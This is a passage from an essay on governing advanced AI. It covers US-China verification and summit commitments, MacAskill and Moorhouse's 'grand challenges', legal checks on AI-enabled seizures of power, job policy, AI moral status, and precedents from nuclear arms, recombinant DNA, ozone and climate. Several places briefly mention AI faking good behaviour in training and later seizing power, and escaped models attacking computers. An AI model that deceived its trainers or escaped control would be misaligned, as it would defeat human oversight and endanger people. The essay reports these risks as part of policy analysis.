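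Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or American interests if they thought US companies were close to AGI. That is also a problem for Anthropic's plan to negotiate from a commanding lead, because a larger lead gives the US more leverage but could also convince China that it must act soon.

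### What an agreement would have to verify

According to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. Agreements work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it. AI in general doesn't meet either condition. Katzke and Futerman, who discuss this research, think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that inspectors could distinguish from ordinary ones.

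That was easier to believe in 2024. The companies now closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public, and they can use the same kinds of chips to train a new model or serve customers. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside commercial data centres, where they could learn valuable trade secrets. The table shows how much they could check with present methods.

| What to check | What is possible today | What is missing |
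|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few companies make the best ones, so governments can monitor sales | A reliable way to find chips that buyers obtain through loopholes |
| Data centres | Satellites and electricity use reveal large sites | Proof of what a site's computers are doing, and a way to spot many small sites working together |
| Large training runs | Auditors and whistleblowers can report on them from inside a company | A way for a rival government to trust those reports |
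| Research into better training methods | Staff can report what they know | Any clear sign that outsiders could look for |

Chips that report on their own use could fill some of these gaps. But *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, lists verification among the technologies that governments still need to speed up. Embedded evaluators are a useful start at individual companies, but the Chinese government has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

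Limits on computing also become less effective over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 90,000 chips today will need 10,000 in two years. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification could therefore give alignment researchers more time, perhaps several years, but it couldn't prevent superintelligence indefinitely.

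An agreement doesn't need perfect inspections. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US needs to be only a little over 90% confident that China isn't building superintelligence. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN process to design verification methods that rivals could use without trusting each other. Designing these methods takes years, so governments that might want an agreement later have good reason to begin now.

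### What governments have signed and what they have said

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The UN General Assembly took up the subject in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared on 21 September that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

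Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the same account.

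These commitments are in writing, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither government's sentence about the channel defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Still, if an escaped American model attacked Chinese computers, a quick call over the channel might stop Beijing from treating this as an attack by the US government. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

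Most of the news about AI from the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came from spoken remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Trump uses the word for all AI, so we can't tell whether they discussed superintelligence in the stronger sense. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how this would work. Being "involved" could mean approving every strike or only switching the system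 on.

Even a firm promise about military decisions wouldn't limit who builds superintelligence or how fast. Chips are the most practical thing to limit, but Trump and Xi didn't resolve their disagreements over AI chips and export controls when they met (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). BigGo Finance reports that the US had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. Amodei wants the US to keep these controls while it works with China on safety. The two aims are compatible, since the Cold War superpowers negotiated arms limits while restricting trade, but China may well ask for chips in return for inspections.

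Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: human oversight, disclosure, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish draft standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The G20 includes the US and China, so the compact could reach the two countries that matter most. But none of its aims would limit the speed of AI development or let one country inspect another's data centres.

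## Is anyone preparing for problems other than losing control of AI?

Most safety tests, shutdown plans and proposed treaties aim only to keep AI under human control. If they succeed, people will still have to decide who commands the most powerful systems, how everyone else earns a living, and whether they owe anything to the AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such decisions could arrive faster than institutions can make them, and that people should start working on them now.

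### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 had come in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the US would have bombed Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

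AI would speed up technology much more than it would speed up human thought, elections or court cases, so people would have less time to respond to each new development. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. Together these would let the number of equally able AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. That is growth of 2,400%, about 600 times the growth rate of human researchers, which is about 4%. This growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of research, but they think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within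 two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

To turn research effort into technological progress, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^−β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. In the model, λ is 0.75 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so a hundred times as many researchers get only about 32 times as much done. β is 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With these values, the usual 4% growth in researchers keeps technology growing at 1.25% a year. Making it grow ten times as fast takes an immediate 21.5-fold jump in research effort, then 40% more effort each year as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times the original level.

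Research also needs laboratories and experiments, which extra thinking can't replace. If thinking makes up 70% of what goes into research and the rest stays fixed, the required increase in research effort rises from 620-fold to 620^(1/0.7), or about 10,000-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after matching human effort. Over a decade, that is a ten million-fold increase, a thousand times what is required. In the aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, a possibility given roughly even odds, and the increase is a hundred trillion-fold.

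### Which problems can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the hardest decisions of such a period "grand challenges". A development qualifies if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best possible civilisation.

| Challenge | Example | Why some of the work may not be able to wait |
|---|---|---|
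| AI takeover | An AI fakes good behaviour in training and seizes power later | It could happen before anyone has an aligned superintelligence |
| Destructive technologies | An aircraft hangar holds an armed, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth | They could arrive early |
| Concentrated power | A leader commands a robot army that never disobeys | It could arrive early, and agreement gets harder once people know who will gain |
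| Locked-in values | A regime staffs itself for ever with copies of one loyal AI | The chance to prevent it could close early |
| Digital minds | Companies create AI systems that may be able to suffer | Early laws and habits could last |
| Space | One country takes most of the solar system's resources | New treaties could set precedents |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that ignore safety and ethics grow fastest | The chance to agree on limits could close early |
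| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can hire the AI equivalent of an army of lobbyists | It could arrive before AI can help people deal with it |

The list also includes sharing the new wealth, and problems that nobody has thought of yet.

Someone who worries only about alignment can reasonably reply that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, and that people can ask an aligned one to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, there is little point in spending more on conventional drug research now. They also think most work on nanotechnology can wait.

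They would start early when a problem will arrive before AI can solve it, when the chance to act will disappear before AI can help, or when work done now would bring AI's help sooner, improve its advice or extend it to more people. For instance, governments could change the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models.

A small group could seize power before AI is superintelligent, because less capable AI could replace the soldiers and officials a dictator depends on. An AI takeover is also easier when powerful humans help the AI. Waiting for superintelligence to restore the balance of power would be useless, because the people who had seized power would control it.

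The chance to prevent this may also pass early. Suppose China thinks it has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence. A deal that guaranteed it 20% of the resulting power and wealth would give it the same share on average, without an 80% risk of getting nothing. The United States could also prefer a guaranteed 80% to a 20% risk of getting nothing, since even part of such enormous wealth would be more than enough. Once one side has won, it has no reason to agree to share. The argument depends on the deal still binding the winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very hard to arrange.

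The first country to claim resources in space could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy. Large-scale asteroid mining would come only after AI had transformed industry, but the next major agreements on space may come around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The evidence for the 2027 date is weak, since it is mostly private correspondence with senior international officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest banning missions beyond the solar system unless most countries consent, so that people could decide who gets other star systems later, with the help of superintelligence. A treaty wouldn't physically stop a country far ahead of the rest, but a clear violation might prompt others to intervene while they still could.

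### Legal limits on seizing power

Democracies already have laws against the abuse of state power. Amodei's US examples are the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the military for domestic policing, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. He thinks these laws don't fully protect against abuses that involve AI. A drone army might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers may refuse. The government can also buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and AI could use that data to infer intimate details of every citizen's life.

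In June Amodei proposed four changes to the law:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge or a legal panel might hold an off switch.
- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, even for law enforcement.
- Congress would close the loophole that lets agencies buy data for mass surveillance.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

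The last of these is probably the easiest to adopt, because courts could build on the existing right to a lawyer. An off switch depends on alignment as well as law, because it is useful only if the weapons respond to it.

Companies could seize power too. Amodei says neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one partial check. His own company designed this limit on his power, so outsiders have good reason to want other checks that it didn't design. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chipmaking across several democracies. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's order seems to violate the constitution. An AI that refuses to help with a coup could replace some of the protection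 that disobedient soldiers now provide.

### Jobs and income

Economic disruption has attracted much broader support for action. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI's economic impact, introduced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that it had almost 2,000 signatories within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the statement's warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

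The statement is four sentences long and asks leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" but doesn't name any. That helps explain how people who disagree about taxes and welfare could all sign it. One signatory, the economist Daron Acemoglu, is known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that he still thinks AI is likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

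A few governments have adopted policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four workplace laws on 30 September (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). One requires employers to disclose AI's role in the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. Another stops them from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The state had already barred California State University from replacing its faculty with AI (Merchant, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026). These laws protect certain jobs and may produce better data on layoffs caused by AI, but they don't replace lost wages. Newsom has also asked officials to study options such as giving residents a stake in shares or wealth funds (*California Gov Newsom Signs AI Executive Order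 to Shield Workers*).

MLex's *South Korea adopts job security support plan amid AI, green transition* (2026) reports that on 9 July South Korea's government adopted a national programme to limit disruption from AI and the move away from fossil fuels, with extra support for young people and other vulnerable groups. According to FnNews (2026), the government also sees a need to compensate workers whose wages fall when they have to change jobs, and cites as one example an insurance scheme under discussion in Denmark that would cover 30–50% of the loss.

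Members of the US Congress have introduced a series of bills, many of them for training programmes, CBS News reports in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden's bill would pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026).

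A year of benefits would help people who can find another job much more than people whose skills no employer needs any more. For the second group, Amodei suggests long-term support such as a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. In a paper on job displacement, Anthropic doubts that retraining would be enough and says it would support rules to slow the displacement of workers if the economy couldn't adapt. It wants any such rules to cover every firm.

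Governments have a better excuse for waiting to prepare for widespread unemployment from AI than for waiting to prepare for seizures of power. Blake notes that it hasn't appeared yet, and governments can raise benefits within months, as many did during the Covid-19 pandemic. But they need a way to tax the gains from AI, and such a tax could be harder to pass once a few very rich owners have the means to resist it.

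### The moral status of AI

An AI system has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, as a dog's do. Many philosophers would say that an AI that can suffer has moral status, but scientists don't agree on how to tell whether an AI can suffer. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 67 specialists, whose median estimate was a 20% chance that digital minds will exist by 2030.

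Rost's index measures how ready 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) are to deal with credible claims that an AI is sentient, meaning that it can feel pleasure or suffering. It takes no position on whether any AI is. Language models scored each jurisdiction from 0 to 100 in six categories, using written criteria, and reviewers then corrected the scores over several rounds. The overall score is a weighted average. Britain came first:

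| Category | Weight | Britain | Average of all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | 20% | 55 | 38 |
| Work by government and other institutions | 15% | 35 | 20 |
| Research | 15% | 70 | 50 |
| Readiness of professions such as law and medicine | 20% | 20 | 17 |
| Public discussion | 15% | 40 | 24 |
| Ability to adapt | 15% | 75 | 50 |
| Overall | | 49 | 33 |

No jurisdiction scored above "Partially Prepared" (40 to 59). Eight reached that level, 21 were "Minimally Prepared", and Russia and Turkey were "Unprepared". Britain benefited from a 2022 animal welfare law that set up a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. Parliament could create a similar committee for AI.

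The exact ranking isn't reliable. Britain's score varied from 42.5 to 50.4 when Rost's team repeated the process, and the Netherlands' from 30 to 50. No independent experts scored the countries, and Rost runs the organisation that produced the index. But the low scores are believable, and may even be too high, because the scores for research and ability to adapt partly measure general competence. China scored 35 for institutional work because it has AI ethics committees, although they deal with security and social stability, not consciousness.

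MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to make it harder to tell what AIs experience. Companies that sell AI companions will want them to seem to have feelings, and companies that sell AI workers will want them to deny having any, so neither behaviour would be good evidence. An AI with the right to own property and refuse work would have less reason to seize power, but it would also start with more power if it tried. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want research into which rights would be desirable before anyone grants many of them. Giving each AI a vote, for example, would let whichever system copied itself fastest decide elections.

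### The case against preparing now

The growth estimates may be wrong. Their thousandfold margin disappears if researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can only be done one after another, as in a model that MacAskill and Moorhouse put in a footnote. Technology then grows in proportion to the logarithm of research effort. Increasing effort ten-millionfold over a decade makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end, but only about seven times as fast on average, so the decade brings 70 years of progress instead of 100, and fewer if ideas also get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear". But they wrote when the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every seven months, and METR now puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

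They reply that much of the preparation costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes, and they compare waiting to trying to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. This is a good argument for research on AI rights, or for a space treaty whose limits apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. It is weaker for spreading data centres across several countries, which could be expensive whether or not the explosion happens.

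Early plans for unfamiliar problems also often go wrong. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own safety rules. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, he says, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Laws would be harder to correct than a company's own rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the next century's problems, so they favour measures that would help with many different problems, such as better forecasting tools and officials who understand AI. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Governments could then prepare rules without enforcing them too early.

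The remaining worry is that this work takes people and money away from preventing a loss of control, which already gets very little of either. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI takeover deserves more attention than it gets, but they think working on it in isolation can make other dangers worse. For example, merging all AGI projects into one would end the race between them but give a few people enormous power.

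The two kinds of work compete more when they need the same people and funders. Labour economists and space lawyers mostly couldn't do alignment research, so their work on other problems takes almost nothing away from it. But research on AI-assisted coups and digital minds often draws on the same small group of funders and researchers as alignment. A high risk of losing control also makes the other work less valuable, but not worthless. If the chance of an AI takeover is 50%, preparing for a future in which humans stay in charge is worth half as much as it would be if that future were certain.

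## How did the world respond to earlier dangers of this kind?

How real governments, companies and scientists handled earlier dangers is a fairer standard for judging the response to AI than how an ideal civilisation would handle them. Experts warned early about nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer, pandemics and climate change. Binding action followed between two years and nearly two decades after the warnings, and the delay depended heavily on who would bear the burden of acting.

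### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, a year before the first atomic bomb exploded. He warned of a postwar arms race and asked for international control of atomic energy. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the meeting mostly left Roosevelt thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

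After Hiroshima, Bohr's idea took only months to become official policy. In March 1946 a US government committee proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The United States would give up its monopoly in stages. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN, telling it that it faced a choice between "the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005). No country could veto the punishment of cheats, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets while the United States could still withdraw. The Soviets proposed the reverse, with the Americans destroying their bombs within three months of a treaty. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which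 amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and the Soviet government would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival. Many American officials also saw no need to hurry. Two senior science advisers had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked the uranium and the precision industry. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. The two countries' combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

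Later agreements were less ambitious but more successful. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with what Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls much weaker "partial measures". In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Tests in the open air are easy to detect from abroad, so the ban needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have agreed never to build a nuclear bomb, and only nine are thought to have one today. The arms limitation talks that followed relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, credits the talks with slowing the arms race, though they didn't much reduce existing arsenals.

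*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews an explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues for why nuclear non-proliferation succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same suspicion could hinder anyone who hopes to negotiate with China from a commanding lead in AI, because the larger the lead, the more an agreement may look like a way of preserving it.

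### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. They feared, for example, that common gut bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

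Two years from warning to enforceable rules is very fast, but the conditions were unusually good. The scientists who called for the halt were among those who wanted to do the experiments. Most depended on public money, which gave the funder an easy way to enforce the rules, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry. The scientists also gave up little, since the halt lasted about seven months and, as *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes, the conference recommended that the research continue. That work also cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace, who found parallels with AI in the novelty of the risks and the complicated reasoning needed to assess them.

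AI researchers once worked under similar conditions, mostly at universities and with little money at stake. Today a researcher at a frontier AI company who wants to halt an experiment has to persuade an employer that has investors.

### The ozone layer

Also in 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told the US Senate that the theory was "purely speculative". American consumers nevertheless cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. A separate 1977 law let officials regulate any substance they could "reasonably"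 expect to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, without waiting for proof.

An international agreement took much longer. Britain and other European producers thought the science too weak to justify the cost, and the Reagan administration at first lost interest. A convention signed in Vienna in 1985 set up scientific cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs (Jehn, 2026). That same year, scientists reported a huge hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The Open University's *The agreement to protect the ozone layer* points out that they signed before anyone had evidence that CFCs caused the hole.

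The small number of CFC producers helped. Maxwell (1997) reports that DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity in the mid-1970s. When companies set up joint safety tests of alternative chemicals after the treaty, the thirteen founding members included the main producers. CFCs weren't especially profitable, and DuPont could expect to beat its competitors in selling the replacements. Jehn notes that the producers changed sides only after they had found substitutes.

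But regulation also helped to create the substitutes, so a government that waited for a finished one before regulating might have waited a long time. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, records that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for alternatives in the late 1970s, when it first faced restrictions, and revived the programme in 1986 as a treaty came closer. According to MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*, DuPont said it spent $500 million in a few years after the agreement.

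The economics mattered even more. President Reagan's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained by making the cuts even if no other country had joined, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty mostly extended to other countries a policy that already served American interests.

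The first treaty only limited CFCs, and governments tightened it repeatedly over the next eight years. Every country has since ratified it. By the time Sunstein wrote, emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone agreements with preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year.

Some AI precautions have similar economics. If the American cost-benefit estimates for modest safety programmes are right, the United States should pay for them whatever China does. Slowing AI development is different, because how much a country loses by slowing down depends on whether others do the same.

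### Pandemics and climate change

Nobody makes money by starting a pandemic, so preparing for one should be easier than regulating an industry. But Britain's plans for pandemic influenza, long its top-ranked risk, were little use against Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the "wrong pandemic". Officials had planned only for influenza, although the SARS coronavirus had spread to many countries in 2003.

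Britain had recognised the danger of a pandemic and had years to prepare, and no interest group wanted one to happen. It still planned for the kind of pandemic it knew best. Governments could make the same mistake with AI if they prepare mainly for cyberattacks, the danger they have seen most so far. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said in *Module 1 Report* that another pandemic is a matter of when, not if. Officials can't say that about an AI takeover, which makes it even harder to keep money and attention on preparing for one.

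Efforts to limit climate change met far stronger opposition. A scientist described the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature in 1896, but broad agreement on the danger came much later. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, came into force in 2005, but it set no limits on China's emissions and the United States refused to ratify it. Most countries joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own target.

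Sunstein attributes the contrast with Montreal to the costs and benefits that governments expected. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every country complied, because cutting fossil fuel use was expensive and much of the benefit would go to others. Sunstein doesn't vouch for those studies, and critics said they left out serious harms, but a government that believed them had little reason to join. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes a broader problem in which the costs of prevention usually come soon and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread more widely.

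### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

The table leaves out pandemics because they have no producers to regulate.

| | Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1997 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Two superpowers | Biologists and their funders | A few large producers and their governments | Nearly every industry and country | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
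| Private profit at stake | Small | Small | Modest | Enormous | Enormous |
| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities | None | Ozone hole | Gradual warming | Break-ins and escapes with limited damage |
| Substitutes | None for the military | Weakened bacteria | Nearly ready | Expensive | Existing or narrower AI |
| Scientific agreement | High | Mixed | High by the end | High | Mixed |
| Time available | Three years until the Soviet bomb | Unknown | Decades | Decades | Unknown, perhaps a few years |

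AI has about as few producers as CFCs did, but as much money is at stake as with fossil fuels. The entry on substitutes is the most debatable. Businesses could get much more value from existing models, and narrow systems can do some of the scientific work that people want from superintelligence. But a company can't offer investors the rewards of automating most human work without building something close to AGI. A company that was ahead on safety might still welcome strict rules, as DuPont did, because its competitors would find them harder to meet.

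Researchers dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons most. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it and reports the common objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies build it, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas greater AI ability might always be worth having. If so, AI rivals will find it harder to agree on a stopping point. Other differences favour agreement on AI. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers had less directly opposed interests than Truman and Stalin had, and knew more about each other.

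Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, but software has no equivalent, so many researchers propose monitoring chips instead. The early nuclear plans are also a precedent for radical ideas, since a government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons seriously considered giving it up. But those plans came soon after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It is hard to know whether an AI disaster large enough to make governments consider similarly radical plans would leave them time to act.

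Ozone is a more encouraging precedent, though it may be too hopeful a guide to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster, involves more varied groups and has more immediate effects on competition. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* disputes the popular story that an alarmed public forced governments to act. Ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems in a US poll a few months after the signing. The aerosol boycott of the 1970s shows that public concern mattered earlier, but the treaty didn't depend on ozone being a top public concern. Polls showing widespread fear of AI may therefore matter less than whether companies and treasuries expect to gain from regulation.

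A more basic objection to all these comparisons is that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't, so a list of famous dangers makes experts' fears look more reliable than they are. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had overreacted. They found only four clear false alarms: a 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and in another third the science was unsettled.

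The true share of wrong warnings could be higher than 4 in 88. Hansen and Tickner counted a warning as wrong only if there was strong evidence that the danger was absent, which is difficult to get. They also excluded alarms that never led to regulation, such as a claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, and those are the ones people forget. Nobody has counted all the warnings experts have given, so we can't use history to estimate how likely the warnings about AI are to be right.

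The recombinant DNA scare may have been a false alarm, since the feared epidemics never came and officials later relaxed the rules. The precautions delayed biologists' work by some months and required some extra equipment. The response to swine flu in 1976, by contrast, caused some deaths. A precaution that people can easily reverse is therefore a reasonable response even to a doubtful warning, while a drastic one needs better evidence.

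### Speed and substance

| Danger | Warning | Binding action | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists' letter, 1974 | US grant rules, 1976 | 2 |
| AI | Statement on extinction risk, 2023 | EU duties for developers, 2025 | 2 |
| Ozone, in the US | Rowland and Molina, 1974 | Aerosol ban, 1978 | 4 |
| Ozone, worldwide | Rowland and Molina, 1974 | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | 15 |
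| Climate change | First UN assessment, 1990 | Kyoto Protocol in force, 2005 | 15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Bohr's appeals, 1944 | Test ban, 1963 | 19 |

AI was among the fastest of these dangers to get binding rules, but that depends on the starting date. The response took twelve years if we count from 2013, when researchers were already modelling a dangerous AI race. Climate change would likewise look far slower if counted from 1896.

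The response to AI has been weaker in substance than these earlier responses. The American aerosol ban cut production of the sprays by nearly 95%, whereas the European and Californian rules for AI don't limit how capable a model may become. The biologists stopped whole classes of experiment across their field for seven months. The nearest equivalent in AI is Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training, which no other company has to match.

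Government cooperation on AI is at about the stage that cooperation on ozone reached with the Vienna Convention in 1985. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has promised to limit anything. The Vienna Convention led to limits within two years, after the ozone hole was discovered and the largest producer came to support them. The talks on the Baruch Plan ended without an agreement, and the nuclear arms race continued.

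Responding as fast as the world did to past dangers may also not be enough for AI. CFCs did their damage slowly, so the world could take 13 years to get from the first warning to a signed treaty. If a treaty on AI took as long after the 2023 statement, it would be signed in 2036, but Christiano's warning of a takeover concerns the years before 2030.

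## Could the present response be reasonable after all?

A treaty in 2036 would come too late if Christiano is right about the timing, but many serious people think he isn't. Others accept that superintelligence may be close and still oppose drastic action. Some of them think nobody knows enough yet to regulate well, some think delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, and some think central control of AI would be the greater danger.

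### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy enormously, but over decades.

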